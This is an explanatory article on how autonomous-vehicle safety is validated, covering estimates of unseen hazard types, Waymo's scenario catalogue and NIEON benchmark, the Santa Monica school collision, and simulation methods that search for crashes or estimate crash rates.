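An operator can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which of the two fleets it resembles. Each fleet meets about 1,000 hazards in its first million miles. In the first fleet, about 368 types occur exactly once, so the estimate is 37%. In the second, about 990 do, so the estimate is 99%. This works only if the operator keeps counting a hazard after fixing it, because a log of failures alone would contain no repeats.

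### What the estimates take for granted

These estimates assume that two people would sort the same log into the same types. In the log of 5,000 encounters, suppose 100 types occur twice, once by day and once at night. An analyst who treats day and night as different types would turn them into 200 types seen once. This raises the number of types seen once from 150 to at least 350, and the estimate from 3% to at least 7%, even though the encounters are the same. Pal and colleagues saw the same effect when they divided 14 activities into 78 finer states.

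Two situations can sensibly be counted as separate when the car has to respond to them differently. Koopman's example, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, is a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car stops, lets the person cross and drives on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". An inventory of objects would count both as one type. Counting by response makes the total less arbitrary, but somebody still has to notice that the responses differ.

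The estimates also assume that encounters are independent, which is often untrue in city traffic. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) lists date, weather, public events and exact location among the factors that can make edge cases occur together. For example, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars at once, as Yoshida describes in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*

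Such clusters make a log look more complete than it is. Suppose 100 of the types in the log each come from one event, such as a marathon or a burst water main, that ten cars drove into on the same day. The log lists each type ten times, so none counts as seen once. If the analyst counts each event as one observation, the log shrinks to 4,100 entries, 250 types occur once, and the estimate doubles to 6%. This correction is easy, but it doesn't solve the other problem with clusters, which is that many cars can fail before anyone has time to write a fix.

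A log covers only one place and period. Hauer and colleagues warn that more recordings from the flatlands are unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains, and an operator that opens in a new city has the same problem. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, counts software updates among the threats to a safety record, but they do less damage to a catalogue. Water mains still burst after an update, so most of the list of types remains valid, though the operator has to establish again which types the car handles. Some of the list may change because a car's own driving affects which situations it meets. Hauer and colleagues describe one version of a system that changes lane into a tight gap and a more cautious version that never tries.

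Finally, the missing types' share of encounters can understate their share of harm. The usual risk calculation, as in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), also weights each scenario by the probability and severity of a crash. Suppose the missing types make up 3% of encounters and lead to a serious crash once in 1,000 encounters, while types in the log lead to one once in 100,000. The missing types would then account for about three quarters of the serious crashes.

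Pal and colleagues offer a version of their estimate that weights each type of situation by its consequences, but nobody can observe the consequences of an unseen type. Yet *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 requires evidence of acceptably low risk from unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones. A Good–Turing estimate can be part of that evidence if the developer can also show how the car responds to something new.

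### Drivers who generalise

Under the heavy-tail argument, each type of hazard needs its own fix, but people don't learn to drive that way. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down, and then realised that the dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a leash he couldn't see. He didn't need an earlier crash with a leash to know to slow down. A driving system that could do the same wouldn't need a separate fix for each type of hazard.

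How much this helps the second fleet depends on how many hazards one fix removes. Suppose its 100,000 hazards come from shared causes, and fixing a cause removes every hazard it produces. If each cause produces 10 hazards, it turns up once per 10 million miles, and after a million miles 90% of the causes are still unseen. If each produces 100, the second fleet does exactly as well as the first. If each produces 1,000, there are only 100 causes, and the fleet has almost certainly encountered all of them after a million miles.

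VVM's researchers catalogued causes instead of events because they hoped for this kind of breadth, and some developers now pursue it with automated tools. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* describes a system that starts from one failure and proposes a wider weakness, such as poor recognition of small, low obstacles that blend into the road. The system then searches the company's recordings for other scenes that would confirm or refute the proposal, and engineers can train the driving model on those scenes.

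Koopman accepts that grouping unusual situations into classes helps, but he has doubts about the fixes. He argues that many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things, and that retraining may fail even for the type of situation it was meant to fix, citing Waymo's trouble with school buses. He suspects that systems trained end to end, from sensor data to driving commands, are especially hard to correct, though he calls this speculation. He would rather have the car ask a remote assistant for help when it can't handle a situation. But the car would first have to detect that the situation is new, and he concedes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in such cases.

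The two sides disagree about a quantity an operator can measure, so evidence could settle much of this. The risk from new types of situation is the chance of meeting one, times the chance that the car fails in it, times the harm that follows. If 3% of unusual encounters are of new types and the car fails in a fifth of those, it fails in 6 of every 1,000 unusual encounters. If better training cuts the failure rate in new types from a fifth to a hundredth, the car fails in 0.3 of every 1,000, even though the log is no more complete.

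To measure this, somebody outside the engineering team would hold back whole types of situation, let the engineers fix others, and compare the car's failures in the held-back types before and after. If those failures fall substantially, the fixes generalise. If they stay level while the engineers' own test results improve, Koopman's second fleet is the better description. Crash totals can't be used to tell whether fixes generalise, because they also fall when a car gets better at common situations.

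Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the first half of such a test in *Dash2Sim*. They rebuilt 2,201 drives through roadworks in 17 American cities from dashcam videos and used them to test planning programs trained on ordinary driving data, which probably contained few roadworks. The best purely learned planner scored 33 out of 100, a rule-based planner 53 and a hybrid of the two 58. The planners received the position of every object, so they didn't have to detect the cones, but they still failed to make the lane changes that the cones required. These are research programs, and a commercial ADS may do much better. Testing one on the same drives before and after its engineers worked on another rare class, such as flooded roads, would show how much that work also improved its driving through roadworks.

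## Waymo's collision tests and the child struck in Santa Monica

Waymo has published one direct measurement of how much its own scenario catalogue missed. Before it opened driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the company sent out cars with test drivers, who took over when they saw trouble. Engineers then simulated what each car would have done without the intervention. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the car was responding to another road user's surprising move. The catalogue had no matching scenario for 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the catalogue did not include.

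Waymo wrote new scenarios to fill these gaps. The paper concludes that the process "converges" to a representative set. Only a second batch of road events with fewer gaps could show that, and the paper reports no such batch.

The catalogue is part of a programme called collision avoidance testing, which checks whether the car brakes or swerves in time when someone else causes an emergency. The programme does not cover sensor failures, emergencies that the car causes, or cars that block a street. Waymo's other methods for finding failures include hazard analysis and "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through recordings of earlier trips.

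### From combinations to 13,000 scenarios

Engineers start with a vocabulary that describes who is involved in a conflict, where each party starts and ends, which signs or signals apply, and what manoeuvres the parties make. They combine these elements and delete the combinations that cannot occur in the ODD or cannot lead to a collision, such as two cars from opposite directions that both turn right. They then add factors that could make the situation harder for the car, including blocked views, steep hills and a low sun.

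Waymo uses crash databases to check that the combinations include every known type of human crash. Police reports contain little about the seconds before an impact, so Waymo takes realistic speeds and accelerations from video and sensor recordings of crashes and near-crashes, and from its own cars' recordings of traffic.

For San Francisco and central Phoenix, the engineers began with the catalogue from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo already ran a service, and looked for ways the new areas differed. Waymo's cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in Chandler. The Chandler catalogue already had people stepping out from behind parked vehicles, but fewer from behind double-parked ones. The engineers added more double-parked cases, including a person who jumps from the back of a delivery truck. They also added pedestrians who break away from a crowd and scooter riders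 who suddenly leave a crosswalk.

The finished catalogue had over 13,000 concrete scenarios. In 48% of them, the possible collision was with a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the rest it was with a vehicle. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and type of road user. One group, for instance, contains vehicles that cut across the robotaxi's path from the side, whether they are turning left, turning right or going straight. Each group has about 370 scenarios on average, far too few to try every combination of speeds, distances and gaps. The engineers chose to cover a wide range of conflicts instead, and they rely on other simulations to search for failures between the tested scenarios.

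### Simulation, with a check on the track

Waymo runs every scenario in simulation because it wants to evaluate a new software version within several weeks, but most of the scenes start from real sensor data. Waymo stages conflicts on a closed track with drivers and mannequins while a car records them, and engineers can later shift a recorded vehicle or change its speed to make the conflict more urgent. Waymo builds fully synthetic scenes for conflicts it can't stage, such as those at high speed or with a tram. The simulator runs the car's own perception and planning software and sets each module's delay to a value the module exceeds only 5% of the time on the road.

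Before each new driverless service starts, Waymo also runs about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. A test driver sits in the car but lets it hit the mannequin if it doesn't stop. Waymo accepts the simulator if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most of them. These conditions guard against a simulator that makes the car look safer than it is. The check works only with soft targets such as mannequins, so it offers much less assurance about conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the catalogue.

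### What counts as a pass

Waymo compares the car with a reference driver model, a mathematical model of a competent human driver in the same scenario. In each of the 35 groups, the car must have no more collisions and no more "serious injury events" than the model. It must also meet both limits across all vehicle conflicts taken together, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury is at least 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, or 1.5% for child pedestrians. The threshold is lower for children because the injury statistics behind the estimate don't account for age, and the lower part of a vehicle is more likely to hit a child.

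The rule applies to totals within a group of scenarios, so the car can hit a pedestrian whom the model would have avoided and still pass, provided the reverse happens at least as often in that group. Scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so a pass doesn't predict a crash rate. A collision that neither the car nor the model can avoid doesn't affect the comparison. Waymo limits the number of these scenarios, and of very easy ones, because they don't help distinguish good driving from bad.

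The software for San Francisco and Phoenix passed on both measures, but one group of pedestrian scenarios had more collisions than under the previous release. The car now braked early for pedestrians whom the previous release had passed closely. This also changed when the reference model began its own evasive action, so the model's results shifted too. Relative to the model there was only one extra collision, and Waymo made no further changes. The benchmark is unusual in that it shifts when the car changes how it approaches a conflict.

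### A driver who never looks away

The reference model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is never drunk or tired and never looks at a phone. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that no such human driver exists.

The model needs a response time, and that requires a moment at which to start the clock. Traditional experiments use a sound or a brake light, as Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains, but a street often provides no such signal. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, start the clock when events begin to contradict what the driver expected. A driver passing a parked van expects the road beside it to stay clear. The surprise begins (T₁) when a child starts to emerge, and ends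 (T₂) when it is plain that she is entering the car's path. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and the response time depends on it through a straight line:

response time = *a* + *b* × (T₂ − T₁)

Waymo fits *a* and *b* to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. People mark T₁ and T₂ by hand, following written rules, so the benchmark depends partly on their judgment. Waymo sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles by using a smaller *a*, which represents a driver who reacts faster. Kusano and colleagues don't give the values.

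Suppose *a* is 0.4 seconds and *b* is 0.5. If the child's ramp-up time is 0.4 seconds, the response time is 0.6 seconds. If a car ahead slows so gently that the ramp-up time is 2 seconds, the response time is 1.4 seconds.

NIEON's deceleration increases by 30 metres per second squared each second until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes 0.28 seconds. At 40 km/h, the car travels 6.7 metres before NIEON starts braking and another 8.9 metres before it stops, for a total of 15.6 metres. If the child is 12 metres away, the car hits her at 28 km/h. If *a* were 0.2 seconds instead of 0.4, the impact speed would be 17 km/h, so the standard for competent driving depends heavily on this parameter.

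The simulation also lets NIEON swerve left or right while braking. Waymo then counts only the best of the three outcomes, which makes the benchmark harder to beat because a human would have to choose in the moment.

Several later publications develop the model. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) presents ways to compute how surprising another road user's behaviour is, for use in development or in the car itself. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed journal article, presents the response-time method. In 2022, Waymo was already building more of its new test scenarios from simulated sensor data and periodically tightening the pass marks. It also uses learned simulators to generate difficult scenes.

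### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's researchers also tested the software on reconstructions of fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They obtained records for 92, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 without knowing why Waymo wanted the reconstructions.

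The researchers then replaced one road user at a time with Waymo's car. They distinguished the initiator, who made the first surprising move, from the responder, who had to react to it. The 91 crashes included 166 of these roles. They dropped 56 because the road user was not in a car or other light vehicle, or was towing something. They dropped another 19 because the road had changed, lay outside the service's map or had a speed limit above 45 mph. This left 91 roles in 72 crashes.

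| Role of Waymo's car | Simulations | Avoided without urgent action | Avoided by hard braking or swerving | Collided, with less risk of serious injury | Struck from behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators is weak evidence of how the software handles difficult situations. The software does not drive drunk, and the researchers let it follow the speed limit and the signals as usual, so it never made the move that had started the crash. The responder results are more informative. More than half of the successes in that role came from ordinary driving, such as slowing early for a car edging into a junction.

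Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's car with NIEON in the 16 responder cases that required urgent action. The car prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON 10. Compared with the original crashes, the car cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. In all six cases where NIEON collided, another road user had turned left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. Waymo's car had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six, mainly because it responded earlier.

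This is modest evidence that the car reacts better than an attentive human. There were only two cases in which one collided and the other did not. If each were equally likely to do better, Waymo would do better in both cases a quarter of the time. The lower injury risk in all six is harder to explain by chance, but all six were left turns at intersections. Seven of the 16 conflicts involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on approaches, and the car and NIEON both avoided a collision in all seven. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Waymo's car avoids more collisions with pedestrians than NIEON does.

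It also does not test how a driver approaches a hazard. NIEON takes over from Waymo's car at the start of the conflict, at the speed the car was already travelling. In one left-turn case, this gave NIEON a slightly higher injury risk than the original human driver, who had been travelling more slowly. Scanlon and colleagues state that the model does not account for "managing occlusions", such as slowing down beside a van that could hide a child. They suggest a separate reference model for this kind of driving.

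All the authors worked for Waymo and used its simulator. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) have since published the comparison with NIEON as an SAE paper, with the same results. The choice of crashes also limits what the study can show. Chandler is a suburb, the study left out freeways, and most of the simulations had no surrounding traffic for the car to swerve into. Like the crashes in GIDAS, these all involved human drivers, so failures peculiar to robotaxis don't appear among them. The dataset also includes only fatal crashes, although most collisions at city speeds kill nobody.

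### Santa Monica, January 23, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but the area near its front-right headlight hit her.

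This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released in March. The girl fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911. The weather was clear and the road dry. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before the impact. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

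The findings do not include an impact speed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car hit the child at under 6 mph. It also says that, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presents the difference as a safety benefit.

Based on NIEON's published braking values, it would have to start braking about 2.1 metres before the impact to slow from 17 to 14 mph. With the same braking, a car would have to start about 4.1 metres before the impact to slow to 6 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2 metres between those points in a quarter of a second, so the claimed advantage requires only a slightly quicker response and is plausible. But the 2024 peer review covered the method for timing responses, not Waymo's application of it to a crash two years later.

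### The driver who slows down earlier

The main difficulty is the phrase "in this same situation". If Waymo used NIEON as its researchers describe it, the imaginary human driver also arrived at 17 mph. The comparison can then show that Waymo's car reacted faster than an attentive person would have at that speed, but not whether an attentive person would have been driving that fast.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its own investigation on January 28. It is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to the agency's description in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny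 after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* questions whether 17 mph was a responsible speed there, whatever the posted limit.

A slightly lower speed would have been enough to avoid the collision. With steady braking, the braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance. A car that starts at 15.9 mph can stop completely in the same distance, because 15.9² is also about 253. At 15 mph, the limit in force less than two seconds earlier, the car would have stopped at least 30 centimetres short of the girl, assuming she appeared at the same distance and the car responded and braked in the same way.

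This calculation has the benefit of hindsight. If the child had appeared a metre closer, a car at 15 mph would have hit her too, and no practical speed would prevent a collision with a child who steps out directly in front of the bumper. Waymo's car was also travelling 8 mph below the limit, and a human driving at 25 mph would have hit her much harder. Waymo's claim depends on how fast careful drivers pass a queue of cars outside a school, which speed measurements on 24th Street during drop-off could settle. The 14 mph comparison is misleading if most attentive drivers slow to 12 mph there, but understates Waymo's advantage if they drive at 20.

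### Listed, tested and still hazardous

The collision happened in a kind of situation that Waymo had already listed. By 2022, its catalogue included pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles, double-parked vehicles and large objects in travel lanes. Kusano and colleagues don't mention a queue outside a school or a child getting out of one of the cars, but that situation is also a case of occlusion.

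Waymo had also specified and tested at least part of the response, braking as soon as the person became visible, and the car seems to have done this well. It is less clear how slowly the car should have approached. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), NHTSA is asking Waymo about the system's "intended behavior in school zones". Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the day it happened.

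If engineers added the Santa Monica collision to the 2022 catalogue using Waymo's own figures, the car would pass. Both the car and NIEON would hit the girl, so they would tie on collisions, but the car would hit her at a lower speed, with a lower risk of injury. Under the rule, the remaining risk of such collisions is acceptable as long as the reference driver does no better. Under ISO 21448, the situation is known and hazardous.

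Waymo could deal with the 106 road events at the start of this section by adding scenarios, but adding more children behind more SUVs would not make the car approach a school more slowly. Even if engineers reduced its speed, the car's results would improve little relative to NIEON's, because NIEON would also start at the lower speed and avoid the same collisions. To reward caution, Waymo would need either the separate reference model that its researchers suggested in 2022, which would choose its own speed beside a queue of stopped cars, or a fixed limit on how fast the car may pass such a queue.

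## Simulated traffic that searches for crashes

Waymo's engineers chose the 13,000 scenarios in their catalogue, and they use other simulations to look for failures in situations that fall between those scenarios. One method is to let a program control the simulated traffic and steer it towards a collision. The program can search for a single failure, or it can help engineers estimate how often failures would occur in real traffic. With the double-parked van, for example, a search might find that the car hits a child who appears 12 metres ahead and walks at 1.5 metres per second, while an estimate might be that the car hits a child once for every million vans it passes. Engineers can start fixing the car with the search result alone, but they need the estimate to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

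*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes two obstacles to both tasks. The "curse of dimensionality" is that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables. The "curse of rarity" is that almost none of those situations are dangerous, so a program that learns from them gets almost no useful feedback. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that even SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving, captured only hundreds of crashes alongside thousands of near-crashes.

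### Pedestrians steered into a car

Engineers first used adaptive stress testing, a method for finding failures, on a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

The method treats everything around the car that can vary as one agent. At each time step the agent picks a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, and the simulator works out how the car responds. The agent receives a score and learns by trial and error which disturbances raise it, a technique called reinforcement learning. The score has three parts:

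- A collision costs nothing.
- A run that ends without a collision costs 10,000 points, plus 1,000 points for each unit of distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- Every step before the end costs log(1 + *M*) points, where *M* is the distance between the disturbance and the expected behaviour, measured in standard deviations.

The large penalty makes any collision score higher than any miss, and the distance term makes a near miss score higher than a distant one. Once the agent can cause collisions, it can improve its score only by causing them with more ordinary behaviour. The search therefore returns the most probable path to a collision that it found, though a more probable one may exist.

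In the experiment, the car approached the crossing at 25 mph with no other traffic. At every step, the agent chose six numbers for each pedestrian, which set the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead, which Koren and colleagues modified to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. The modified model ignored anyone still on the kerb, and they state that it is not a safe model.

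The agent caused a collision in all three set-ups. In two of them, a pedestrian turned and walked into the car, which gave the designers nothing to fix. In the other, the pedestrian kept walking and the car reacted too late because it had ignored them until they stepped off the kerb. This was also by far the most probable collision by the study's measure, on which lower scores mean more probable. It scored 1.7 points, against 52 and 62 for the other two. The remedy is to make the car watch people before they step off the kerb.

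Koren and colleagues compared a neural network with a tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves, as ways of searching for crashes in a simulator. With two pedestrians, the network needed about 1 million simulator steps and the tree search needed 1.6 billion. The network needed less than 1% as many steps as the tree search in two set-ups, but 43% as many in the one where the car was to blame. Their conclusion that the network needs less than 1% as many steps therefore doesn't hold for that set-up.

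The penalty for a disturbance only roughly reflects its probability. Ten disturbances of one standard deviation each add up to a penalty of 6.9 points, while a single disturbance of ten standard deviations adds only 2.4. But the pedestrian model in the experiment uses a normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability density falls with *M*²/2, so the single large disturbance is less likely than the ten small ones by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. A search with this score can therefore rank one large, sudden movement above a series of small ones and wrongly report it as the more probable failure.

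### Unavoidable crashes and repeated ones

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, showed that an unguided search can keep finding the same unhelpful failure. They simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing, counted any approach closer than half a metre as a failure, and searched for 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

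They tried two changes to the score. One added points for failures in which the cars and pedestrians took different paths from those in earlier failures. With the same number of search rounds, the program again returned 25 failures, but this time the car came too close to a pedestrian in four of them and the second car came too close to the first in six. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

The other change counted a collision only if the car had broken a rule. Corso and colleagues took the rules from part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the distance a car must keep and how it must brake when that distance becomes too short. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found without the rules, but in most of those found with them, it behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one of these, sensor errors kept the car from stopping at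 all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

Filtering by fault can also remove useful failures. Under this study's rules, a car's behaviour can count as improper only once a collision is imminent. In one of the study's examples, the car brakes hard and still hits the pedestrian, yet the rules classify its behaviour as proper at every step. A collision like the one in Santa Monica might also be filtered out, even if a slower approach would have prevented it. Waymo's reference driver model has a similar gap.

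### From driving software and near misses to tests

Recent searches use more information about the software or about earlier tests. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults in the planning software of Baidu's open-source Apollo platform, version 7.0.0. The planner sorts each moment into one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or turning right at a traffic light. The researchers used the code to identify 80 possible transitions between scenes, including from a scene back to itself. They combined these with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles, based on ISO 34502, but could not run every transition, partly because the simulator's maps lacked some of the necessary markings.

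A program then altered how the other vehicles behaved, ran each version in a simulator, and made further changes to the highest-scoring ones. The car failed a test if it collided, stopped moving or did not complete its trip. Counting stopped cars as failures matters on dense streets because a search that rewards only collisions does not steer toward cases where a robotaxi waits indefinitely behind a van.

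The program ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours. Kim and colleagues reduced these to 156 distinct cases and then, by examining them by hand, to 15 root causes. Each cause accounted for about 35 of the original failures on average, so the total number of failures is a poor guide to how much needs fixing. They patched four of the causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

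They also measured how much of the planner's code the tests exercised. The tests ran 84% of its functions but produced only 63% of the possible outcomes of its decisions. Testing the rest might reveal more faults, but even complete coverage would not guarantee that the tests included a situation for which nobody had written code.

Another approach searches tests that the car has passed for near misses, such as another vehicle crossing the car's path just too slowly to hit it. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a program that reruns the few seconds around each near miss with small changes, such as replacing a vehicle with another model or altering its steering. In a study of 34,416 simulations, Foresee found 129% more failures than choosing moments at random and 38% more than an existing program that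 predicts failures.

Near misses are a sensible place to look, and simulating short scenes takes less computing than simulating whole trips. But how realistic the results are depends on the changes. Foresee picks the new steering angle at random from all the values the simulator accepts, some of which would be strange choices for a human driver. Its checks prevent impossible starting positions, such as overlapping vehicles, but they don't show how often drivers make such choices.

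### Tests written from crash reports

A search can avoid absurd situations by starting from real crashes. Parashar and Fan, who sorted robotaxi crash reports into templates, used a language model to turn them into simulations. The model first shortened each report to the details that mattered for the test. It then chose the road, speeds and starting positions, and finally adjusted these numbers based on the results, for instance to reduce the smallest gap between two vehicles. To limit the number of scenarios, they grouped similar reports into 20 clusters and generated one scenario for each.

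The shortened version can differ substantially from the original report. If a crash does not suit the simulator or the driving program, the language model replaces it with a plausible alternative. The researchers considered some crashes irrelevant, including those caused by another driver's negligence. A test based on a replacement may still be useful, but it is not evidence that such a crash has occurred.

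Police and investigators' reports also leave out many details that a simulator needs. Safa and colleagues use a language model to read crash reports and sketches, and fill some of these gaps with default values and others with ranges. They ran 2,000 variations of each scenario with Autoware, an open-source driving system, while a monitor checked for violations of 11 Californian traffic rules. The tests consistently reproduced the violations described in the reports, such as crossing into the oncoming lane or running a red light. This is good evidence that the translation from report to simulation preserves the main event, but the tests don't measure how often Autoware would meet that event on a street.

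A third method uses crash data while the simulation is running. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which retrieves information from real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses it to guide several simulated road users at once. The other vehicles can then react to the car under test instead of repeating a fixed script.

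### How to count crashes that happen too often

None of these searches gives a crash rate. SafePlanner's 20,635 tests produced 520 failures, but that 2.5% depends on how the program chose its tests. As *TeraSim* (2025) points out, scenarios that engineers select in advance do not occur in the same proportions as events in natural traffic.

The direct way to estimate a rate is to simulate natural traffic and count the crashes. If the probability of a crash is *P* per run, *n* runs produce about *nP* crashes. For rare events, the standard deviation of this count is about √(*nP*), so the relative standard error is

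√(*nP*) / *nP* = 1/√(*nP*)

Estimating a crash rate with a relative standard error of 10% requires 100 simulated crashes. If a crash occurs once in a million runs, plain simulation needs about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for the change. Let *x* be everything that the surrounding traffic does in one run, *p*(*x*) its probability in natural traffic, and *c*(*x*) equal to 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is the sum of *p*(*x*) over all the runs that end in a crash:

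*P* = Σ *c*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

Now let the simulator generate traffic with different probabilities, *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*P* = Σ *c*(*x*) [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average of *c*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) in the altered traffic. Testers can therefore run the altered traffic, weight each crash by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and divide the sum of the weights by the number of runs. This estimate is correct on average, as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero for every crash that can occur in natural traffic.

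Suppose a child steps out from behind one van in 10,000, and the car hits one in 100 of these children. The crash probability is one in a million. The testers make a child step out in half of the runs, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, they expect 10,000 children and 100 crashes. Their estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of 10%. Plain simulation would need 100 million runs, 5,000 times as many, to reach the same relative standard error.

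The ideal *q*(*x*) would produce only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every weight would then equal *P*, so a single run would give *P* exactly. Nobody can construct that distribution without already knowing *P*, so practical methods try to learn an approximation.

### The Michigan experiment

Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to produce such an approximation. They first needed a model of natural traffic, because vehicles in their simulator, SUMO, follow rules designed to prevent all crashes. They replaced those rules with probabilities from two large collections of driving recordings at the University of Michigan. Every tenth of a second, each simulated vehicle has 33 options: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations ranging from hard braking to brisk speeding up. The model gives each option a probability based on the vehicles' current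 positions and speeds.

The test traffic follows this model almost all the time. When a situation becomes critical, the program selects the most dangerous vehicle, and the neural network sets the probability that that vehicle will make a dangerous manoeuvre. The other vehicles continue to behave naturally.

The weight for a run is the product of the weights at each step. Steps at which all the vehicles follow the natural probabilities have a weight of 1. Suppose a driver in the next lane would naturally cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the network raises this to 1 in 10. If the driver cuts in, that step has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If the driver doesn't, the weight is 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. If a run has three such steps and the driver cuts in only at the third, its weight is about 1.11 × 1.11 × 0.001, or 0.00123.

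The curse of rarity makes this network hard to train, since nearly all the steps have no bearing on a crash. Feng and colleagues removed those steps from the training data and connected the remaining ones. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes into it. The researchers kept the two manoeuvres and dropped the 28 steps between them, so the program could link the first manoeuvre to the crash more directly.

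In a simpler test of the idea, a network controlled eight vehicles and earned points for every crash. It made no progress when trained on all the data, but it learned to cause crashes once 99.3% of the steps were removed. The task rewarded crashes regardless of how likely they were, and in one of them three vehicles surrounded the car together.

Leaving uneventful steps out of training does not bias the crash estimate. If no manoeuvre would change the chance of a crash, the step adds only noise to training, and Feng and colleagues prove that removing it leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. In practice, they identified critical steps by approximating the chance of a crash over a short period, such as the next second. If this approximation missed important steps, the network could become worse at finding crashes, but the final estimate would still use the weights from complete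 runs.

In the basic simulation, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed about once in 6 million runs in natural traffic and once in 310 runs in the altered traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Reduction |
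|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: 400 m on a two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulation: 25 km on a three-lane motorway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulation: a busy German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
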